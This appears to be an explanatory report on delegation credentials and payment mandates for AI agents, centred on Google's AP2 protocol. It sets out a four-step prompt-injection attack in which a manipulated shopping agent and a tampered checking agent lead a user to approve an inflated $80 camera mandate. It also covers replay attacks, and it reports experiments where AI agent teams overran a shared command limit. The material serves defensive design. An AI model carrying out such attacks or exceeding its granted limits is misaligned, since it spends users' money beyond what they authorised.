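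Researchers disagree about whether a grant should itself be a W3C credential. Diaconu and colleagues put delegation rules inside the agent's credential, including how many further links it may create and which permissions it must keep to itself. Saavedra Martinez (2026), in *Interoperable Architecture for Digital Identity Delegation for AI Agents with Blockchain Integration*, makes the grant a separate signed object. A verifier then evaluates

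Verify(C, π, Δ, P, S) = true or false

where C is the set of credentials, π the proof that the agent controls them, Δ the chain of grants, P the verifier's policy and S the current revocation status. This keeps facts about an agent apart from permissions that a user may change for each task. Either arrangement allows the same intersection check.

### Why a total limit needs shared state

Suppose Wayfarer's agent divides Maria's trip between a flight agent and a hotel agent, and gives each a limit of $400. Both limits are below Maria's $500 limit, so both delegation chains are valid. The flight agent buys a $400 ticket, the hotel agent books a $400 room, and Maria has spent $800. The airline and the hotel each checked every signature and limit correctly, but neither could see the other purchase.

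A single agent could also overspend by using one $400 grant at two different airlines. Prakash states that the budgets in his tokens are ceilings for each token, not running balances. A verifier does not add up past spending, so the software that runs the agents has to enforce the total.

More signatures would not help, because the missing information is outside the chain. *Global Coherence* (Heng, 2026) proves a general version of this result, that agents cannot protect a shared budget if each checks only its own spending.

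One solution is to divide the budget into quotas, such as $300 for the flight and $200 for the hotel. This is simple, but if the flight costs only $220, the hotel agent can't use the remaining $80. Someone also has to stop each agent from spending its quota twice. The alternative is a shared ledger that records all spending and blocks any purchase that would exceed the total budget.

Showing agents how much of a limit remains does not reliably keep them within it. Heng tested a team of three AI agents on a task with a shared limit of 20 commands. The team exceeded the limit in all five runs, using about three times as many commands as allowed. When the agents could see the current count, they still exceeded the limit in four runs out of five. When the surrounding software refused the 21st command, every run stopped at 20. Five runs of one task are too few to estimate how often agents exceed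 such limits.

Blackburn, Hines and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Authority*, a white paper from the company ChainIT, describe a ledger for payments. Before an agent can pay, it must reserve the money. In their example, an agent has $5,000 left in its monthly allowance when two requests for $4,000 arrive at once. The ledger processes them one at a time, so the first succeeds and the second fails. For Maria's trip, the rule would be:

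approve a purchase only if money already spent or reserved + new amount ≤ $500

The $400 flight passes because it keeps total spending below $500, but the $400 hotel fails because it would bring the total to $800. The ledger must check the balance and reserve the money in one indivisible step. Otherwise, both agents could read a balance of $500 before either purchase reduced it. *Provable Authority* then adds a credential that works once, for one exact transaction, and lasts only seconds or minutes. The payment system recomputes a hash of the transaction and rejects the payment if the amount or recipient has changed.

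Failures complicate the accounting. Suppose the airline charges Maria's card but its confirmation gets lost. If the ledger then records the payment as failed and releases the $400, another agent can spend the money again. Blackburn and colleagues treat such a payment as unknown until the payment system confirms whether it went through. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (2026) takes a similar approach, in which sending a request never returns money to the budget. It cites a collection of 63 budget overruns in systems already in use.

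The ledger works only if every payment goes through it. If a merchant accepts Maria's delegation credential but charges her card directly, the charge won't count toward her total. The ledger also removes some of the independence that makes W3C credentials attractive. The airline can check a chain of signatures without contacting Maria's provider, but to enforce her total it has to contact whoever runs the ledger, and that party can see her purchases.

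### How quickly a person can withdraw a grant

Maria may want to cancel her grant because she has changed her mind or learned that an attacker has taken over her agent. The OpenID Foundation's white paper calls revocation in chains of delegation "largely unsolved". If agents have passed on narrowed grants offline, Maria's provider may not know which sub-agents hold them. Cancelling her original grant stops those sub-agents only if each merchant checks the status of the whole chain, so Diaconu and colleagues recommend that every grant identify the ones before it. They let each organisation decide how often to check and how long to rely on stored results.

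Prakash mostly avoids the problem by preferring tokens that last less than an hour. A stolen token soon expires, but an agent can make many purchases in an hour, so the white paper also suggests limiting the number of operations. A grant for one booking can do less damage than a grant for unlimited bookings, however late the revocation arrives. But if the agent can use the grant at several merchants, they again need a shared record to count the operations.

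Blackburn and colleagues set a maximum age for revocation information according to the risk:

current time − time of last status record ≤ maximum permitted age

Suppose the airline accepts status records up to ten minutes old for small purchases and has one from 9:55. If Maria withdraws the grant at 9:56, the airline may continue to accept it until 10:05. Blackburn and colleagues require a live check instead for a new recipient, a large sum or an irreversible payment. A live check shortens the delay but reveals the transaction to the status service as it happens, a disclosure that shared status lists would avoid.

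A provider can also send out revocations without waiting for merchants to ask. The OpenID Foundation's standard for this, the Shared Signals Framework, can deliver them almost immediately to services that support it. No method reaches every service at once, and Blackburn and colleagues decline to promise instant revocation everywhere. Revocation also does not cancel a flight that the agent has already booked.

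### Apparent authority

If Maria's agent exceeds its authority, someone has to bear any resulting loss. South and colleagues look to the law of agency, which governs when one person's acts bind another. Under the doctrine of apparent authority, a principal can be responsible for an act that a third party reasonably believed the agent had authority to perform, even if the principal never allowed it. This means businesses don't have to investigate every representative they deal with.

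South and colleagues argue that verifiable delegation would reduce the need for this doctrine, because a merchant could check an agent's actual authority instead of judging by appearances. They also point to the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which 49 US states have adopted. Under this law, if two parties agree on a security procedure and one fails to follow it, the other may be able to escape the consequences of an error that the procedure would have caught. Checking a delegation token could serve as such a procedure. If the airline had agreed to check tokens but skipped the check, Maria would have a better argument for cancelling a mistaken booking.

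The legal argument has limits, some of which South and colleagues acknowledge. Agency law developed for human agents, and they are unsure how courts will apply ideas such as intent and consent to AI systems. They discuss a case in which Air Canada denied responsibility for information from its website's chatbot and lost. The case supports holding a company responsible for its own chatbot, but it does not settle whether a customer must pay for a purchase her agent made against her instructions.

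A valid credential could strengthen a merchant's claim against Maria. In the $800 example, the hotel received a properly signed grant for $400 and had no way to see the flight purchase. It could argue that it reasonably believed the agent had authority to book the room, although the booking broke Maria's overall limit. Her position would probably be stronger if the grant had included the $500 total limit and where to check the balance, because a hotel that ignored this information would find it harder to argue that its belief was reasonable.

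## Signed purchase mandates for shopping agents

Companies have taken delegation credentials furthest in payments, where a shop and a bank both need evidence that an agent may spend someone's money. The most developed design is the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google proposed in September 2025 with PayPal and other companies. AP2 calls its delegation credentials "mandates". In April 2026 Google released version 0.2, which has detailed rules for purchases made while the shopper is away. Google also gave the protocol to the FIDO Alliance, the industry body behind passkeys.

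### Roles and mandates

AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* defines five roles, and one company may fill several of them:

- The shopping agent finds products and puts together the order.
- The merchant supplies the goods and signs the final order, called the checkout.
- The credential provider, such as a digital wallet, keeps the shopper's payment details and releases a payment token for the purchase.
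- The merchant's payment processor collects the money.
- The trusted surface is the screen where the shopper reviews and approves a mandate.

AP2's designers assume that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection, so they treat every AI agent as a potential attacker. A language model therefore must not run the trusted surface. If a model controlled the screen, an attacker could make it display a $50 limit while requesting a signature for $500. Ordinary software can show exactly the fields it is about to sign. The trusted surface might be part of a wallet app, a phone's operating system, or a separate part of the agent's own app.

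There are two types of mandate. A checkout mandate shows the merchant what the agent may buy. A payment mandate shows the credential provider, the card network and the payment processor how much the agent may pay, and to whom. Each type has a closed form, which covers one exact purchase, and an open form, which sets limits for a later purchase. A shopper who is present approves the closed mandates directly. A shopper who wants the agent to buy something later approves open mandates, and the agent then signs the closed ones itself.

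### A $199 pair of shoes

The AP2 documentation includes a complete example of a purchase in the shopper's absence. Suppose that the shopper is Maria and the agent is Wayfarer's. Maria first approves an open checkout mandate, simplified here:

```json
{
  "vct": "mandate.checkout.open.1",
  "constraints": [
    { "type": "checkout.line_items",
      "quantity": 1,
      "acceptable_items": ["SuperShoe Limited Edition Gold"] },
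    { "type": "checkout.allowed_merchants",
      "allowed": ["Demo Merchant"] }
  ],
  "cnf": "(the agent's public key)",
  "iat": 1777342357,
  "exp": 1777345957
}
```

The last two fields give the start and end times, which are 3,600 seconds apart, so the mandate lasts an hour. The "cnf" field contains the agent's public key, so anyone using the mandate must prove they hold the matching private key. Maria also approves an open payment mandate, which limits the price to $200 and names the same merchant. It includes a hash of the open checkout mandate, so nobody can use it to pay for an unrelated order.

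The agent then obtains a signed checkout from the merchant for the shoes at $199. It signs a closed payment mandate 13 seconds after the start time and a closed checkout mandate 6 seconds later. Hashes link the documents:

hash in closed checkout mandate = hash in closed payment mandate = H(merchant's signed checkout)

Each closed mandate also contains a hash of the open mandate it relies on. If the merchant raised the price to $210, the new checkout would have a different hash and the closed mandates would no longer match it. The agent could sign new mandates, but the credential provider would reject the payment because $210 exceeds Maria's limit.

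The merchant and the payment side check different parts of the purchase:

| Party | What it checks | What it does not need to see |
|---|---|---|
| Merchant | The checkout mandates have valid signatures, the hash matches the merchant's latest checkout, and Maria allowed this item and this merchant | Maria's card details and her $200 limit |
| Credential provider and card network | The payment mandates have valid signatures, and the amount and merchant are within Maria's limits | What Maria is buying |
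| Merchant's payment processor | The payment token is valid for this checkout | What Maria is buying |

The payment side can use the hash to identify the order without learning that it is for shoes. Random data in the merchant's signature protects the hash against guessing. If Maria had approved three shops, the agent would use selective disclosure to reveal only the one it chose. Some of this privacy is lost if one company fills several roles.

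The division also means nobody checks the whole purchase when it happens. If a dishonest merchant manipulated the agent into signing for different shoes, the credential provider would see only an acceptable price and an approved merchant. In a dispute, someone could find the mismatch by comparing the two sets of mandates and the signed receipts that AP2 requires for each.

### Who signs for the shopper

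In this example, Wayfarer, the agent's provider, signs Maria's open mandates with its own key, not Maria. AP2 allows this if the merchant and the credential provider trust Wayfarer to sign only after Maria has approved the mandate on a trusted surface. Wayfarer must prevent the agent from using this key. The signature therefore proves that Wayfarer vouched for Maria's consent, and the merchant has to decide whether to believe Wayfarer.

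Alternatively, Maria's wallet could hold a credential from an issuer that merchants already trust, such as her bank. The wallet would sign the mandate with a key linked to that credential. Maria could use one credential with many agents, and merchants would not need to evaluate every agent company. But she would have to obtain the credential first, which the simpler arrangement does not require.

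Verifiable Intent, which Mastercard developed with Google and also contributed to FIDO, concerns this kind of evidence. Nishant Kaushik, FIDO's chief technology officer, describes three main elements. It links the user to a cryptographic key, often through authentication on the user's device. It records what the user authorised, including any limits and rules for delegation. It uses selective disclosure so that a merchant and a card issuer can each see a different part of the record.

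Kaushik calls AP2 the coordination layer, which defines and communicates permissions, and Verifiable Intent the evidence layer, which proves them. A bank deciding whether to approve a card payment could check the evidence itself instead of relying on the agent company's logs. Verifiable Intent can also work with protocols other than AP2. In practice the two overlap, since AP2's mandates are already signed evidence of what a user approved.

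### Are the mandates W3C credentials?

When PayPal announced its support for AP2, Mehrotra (2025) wrote in *Agent Payments Protocol* that "All mandates are expressed as W3C Verifiable Credentials." At the time, AP2's three types were cart, intent and payment mandates. Version 0.2 replaced these with the checkout and payment mandates described above and specifies the SD-JWT format for both.

An SD-JWT is a signed container, and W3C's standard for enveloping proofs allows it to hold a W3C credential. The contents must then follow the W3C data model, with the context, type, issuer and subject fields shown in the airline example.

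Maria's AP2 mandate uses a "vct" field to identify its type, following an IETF format for SD-JWT credentials that is separate from the W3C's. It lacks the context and credential subject that W3C credentials require, so software for W3C credentials would reject it. The AP2 documentation calls mandates "verifiable digital credentials", a general term for signed digital credentials of any format. The method for chaining a closed mandate to an open one comes from Delegate SD-JWT, an individual author's draft.

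W3C's standard therefore has a smaller role in agent payments than PayPal's announcement suggested. AP2 shares the standard's basic ideas, including issuers, holders, verifiers and proof of possession, but doesn't use its data model. AP2 allows other credential formats in principle, so someone could define a W3C version of the mandates.

AP2 has no rules for deciding which agents are trustworthy and leaves this to the surrounding shopping protocol. A merchant could also ask Wayfarer's agent for a W3C credential to establish who operates it, then check an AP2 mandate to see whether Maria authorised the purchase.

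### Bad purchases within the limits

AP2 does not prevent an attacker from using prompt injection to make Maria's agent choose a poor product, but the mandate limits the damage. Because Maria approved only one shoe from one merchant, the agent can at worst pay $200 for it instead of $199. If she had approved twenty products from ten merchants, the agent could choose the worst of them at the highest permitted price, and every signature would still be valid.

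An attacker can do more harm by influencing the limits before the shopper approves them. Aviv, Gandhi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Mandate*, demonstrated this with a user who wants one camera for no more than $50. Their shopping system includes a second AI agent that compares each draft mandate with the user's request. The attack has four steps:

1. An update changes the second agent's instructions, so that it accepts deviations from the request if the context seems to justify them.
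2. The merchant's catalogue claims that a $50 purchase may need authorisation for up to $80. The merchant's price tool also returns a range of $50 to $80 and does not name a payee.
3. The shopping agent drafts a mandate with an $80 limit and no restriction on who receives the money. The second agent raises no objection.
4. The trusted surface presents the higher limit as room for extra costs at checkout. The user approves it, and the merchant later charges $80 for the same camera.

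This attack works without a forged signature, even if the trusted surface hides nothing. Keeping language models out of the consent screen guarantees little if a manipulated model drafts what the screen displays. The signed records would also help the merchant in a dispute, because they show that the user approved a limit of $80.

Aviv and colleagues propose that the trusted surface show the exact maximum, clearly flag any mandate that allows any payee, and reject a maximum above the user's own limit. They also want agents to ignore a merchant's reasons for raising the limit. These measures would stop the camera attack, but only if the user's limit reaches the software in structured form rather than through a language model that an attacker could also manipulate.

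The camera attack is one of five that Aviv and colleagues demonstrated. They identified 48 threats to AP2 version 0.2 and rated eight as high-risk in at least one of the five system designs they considered. They built their own test system because no complete public deployment of AP2 was available. Their demonstrations show that the attacks can work, but not how often they would succeed against a real service.

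Some of the 48 threats concern responsibility for problems after a purchase. For example, a mandate may name an online marketplace as the merchant while a hidden seller sets the price and ships the goods. The signatures would then identify the marketplace but not the seller responsible for the problem.

### Using a mandate twice

Suppose Maria's agent buys the shoes, then uses the same open mandates to buy a second pair. The second checkout has its own hash, and $199 is again below her limit. Each purchase satisfies the rules in the mandates, but Maria has spent $398 on two pairs when she wanted one.

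AP2 prohibits this. After signing a closed mandate, the agent may not sign another from the same open mandate unless it receives a receipt showing that the first failed. But this rule relies on the agent, which AP2 treats as a potential attacker. The security section assigns the duty to the agent's "non-deterministic portion", meaning the language model. This may be a drafting error, because the implementation advice suggests that ordinary software could check each closed mandate before signing it with the agent's key. That would be much safer, but a merchant cannot tell whether Wayfarer has set up its agent this way.

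The credential provider can more easily catch the second purchase because it receives the same open payment mandate both times. Version 0.2 allows it to reject overlapping mandates but does not require it to. For recurring purchases with a total budget, however, whoever checks the budget must add up the earlier payments. Blackburn and colleagues' ledger design goes further by requiring the payment system itself to mark a one-use credential as used.

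An attacker might also copy a closed mandate, perhaps from a server's logs, and submit it again in a replay attack. Software can replay a mandate by accident when it retries a payment after a lost connection. *Zero-Trust Runtime Verification for Agentic Payment Protocols* (Lan, Kaul and colleagues, 2026) studies replay in the original version of AP2. The researchers, who work at eBay, put a verifier between the agent and the merchant and gave it two extra checks.

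For the first check, the mandate includes a hash of the circumstances in which the agent may use it:

context hash = H(task ‖ agent ‖ merchant ‖ permitted action)

The verifier recomputes the hash from the actual request and rejects the mandate if the two hashes differ. This prevents someone from using a mandate at another merchant or for another task. For the second check, each mandate contains a unique number. The verifier records the number the first time it receives it and rejects any later request with the same number. It must look up and record the number in one indivisible step, or two simultaneous requests could both succeed.

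Lan and colleagues tested four versions of the verifier with simulated agents and a mock merchant:

| Verifier | Same mandate submitted again | Mandate used in another context |
|---|---|---|
| Signature and expiry only | Accepted | Accepted |
| With context hash | Accepted | Rejected |
| With one-use number | Rejected | Accepted |
| With both | Rejected | Rejected |

In a run of 5,000 requests, the basic verifier stopped none of the attacks, while the full version stopped all of them and rejected no legitimate requests. At 10,000 requests per second, the full version took about 3.8 milliseconds per request, most of it spent checking the signature.

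The perfect scores have limited significance because a verifier that keeps no record of past requests cannot detect a repeated one. The more useful results are that the two checks stop different attacks and add little overhead. In version 0.2, each closed mandate also names its intended recipient and contains the hash of one checkout, which makes a stolen copy much harder to use elsewhere.

A one-use number would still not stop Maria's agent from buying a second pair of shoes, because the agent would sign a new closed mandate with a new number. To prevent this, the verifier would also have to record that the agent had already used the open mandate. Lan and colleagues also acknowledge that their method cannot stop a manipulated agent from obtaining a valid mandate and using it for a harmful purpose.

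Jiang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *A Formal Analysis of Agent Payment Protocols*, looked for such problems more systematically in AP2 and three other protocols. They used Tamarin, a program that tries to prove that a protocol model satisfies a security rule or to find a sequence of steps that breaks it. They assumed that an agent might take any action the protocol permits, including ones the user did not want. Of the 86 cases they examined, 40 were new findings and the other 46 reproduced known problems or served to calibrate the method. They conclude that the authorisation, payment and delivery can fail to match even when every step of a purchase is valid on its own.

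### No delegation between agents

Version 0.2 of AP2 also lacks rules for passing a mandate from one shopping agent to another, which its designers consider possible but left out of scope. Maria's open mandate contains only the key of Wayfarer's agent, so a specialised shoe-buying agent could not use it. Wayfarer could share the private key, but the records would no longer show which agent made the purchase. Maria could instead approve a separate mandate for each agent, but she would need another way to enforce a total limit.

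### Unfinished standards and limited use

Two FIDO working groups, one on agent authentication and one on payments, are developing the AP2 specification, which is not yet an established industry standard. In the World Economic Forum's *Why trust in AI agents requires open global standards*, published on 18 September 2026, FIDO's chief executive, Andrew Shikiar, was still urging the industry to create open standards for agent transactions. Hsu and colleagues wrote the same month that no published standard specifies what a deployed agent may do in a form that others can test. AP2's constraints specify this for individual purchases, but not for an agent's work as a whole.

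EMVCo, which maintains the technical specifications for payment cards, has released a draft framework for card payments by agents for comment. The framework would let the companies involved in a card payment see what the consumer had authorised (PYMNTS, *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments*, 2026). Ant International, Visa and Mastercard are also trying to make their agent payment protocols work together (McConvey, *Ant International, Visa, Mastercard work to make agentic protocols interoperable*, 2026). In Europe, FIDO and a project called WE BUILD see the EU's digital identity wallets as a foundation for purchases by agents (McConvey, *EUDI Wallet provides baseline target for standards to enable agentic commerce*, 2026).

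Live payments with AP2 are much less well documented than corporate support for it. In PayPal's announcement, Mehrotra mostly described what the company could do with mandates, such as adding them to its fraud checks and dispute process. Google's sample agents use simulated payment companies. In its AP2 documentation, Google directs merchants who want to sell through Gemini to the Universal Commerce Protocol, with AP2 as an optional addition for purchases in the shopper's absence. Aviv and colleagues still had no complete public deployment to test when they published their study in August 2026.

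Software already makes payments on a large scale through another protocol, x402, which lets a program pay for a web resource as part of requesting it. Jiang and colleagues cite x402's own figure of more than 75 million transactions in a recent 30-day period. An x402 payment does not require an AP2 mandate, so this figure is not evidence of AP2's adoption.
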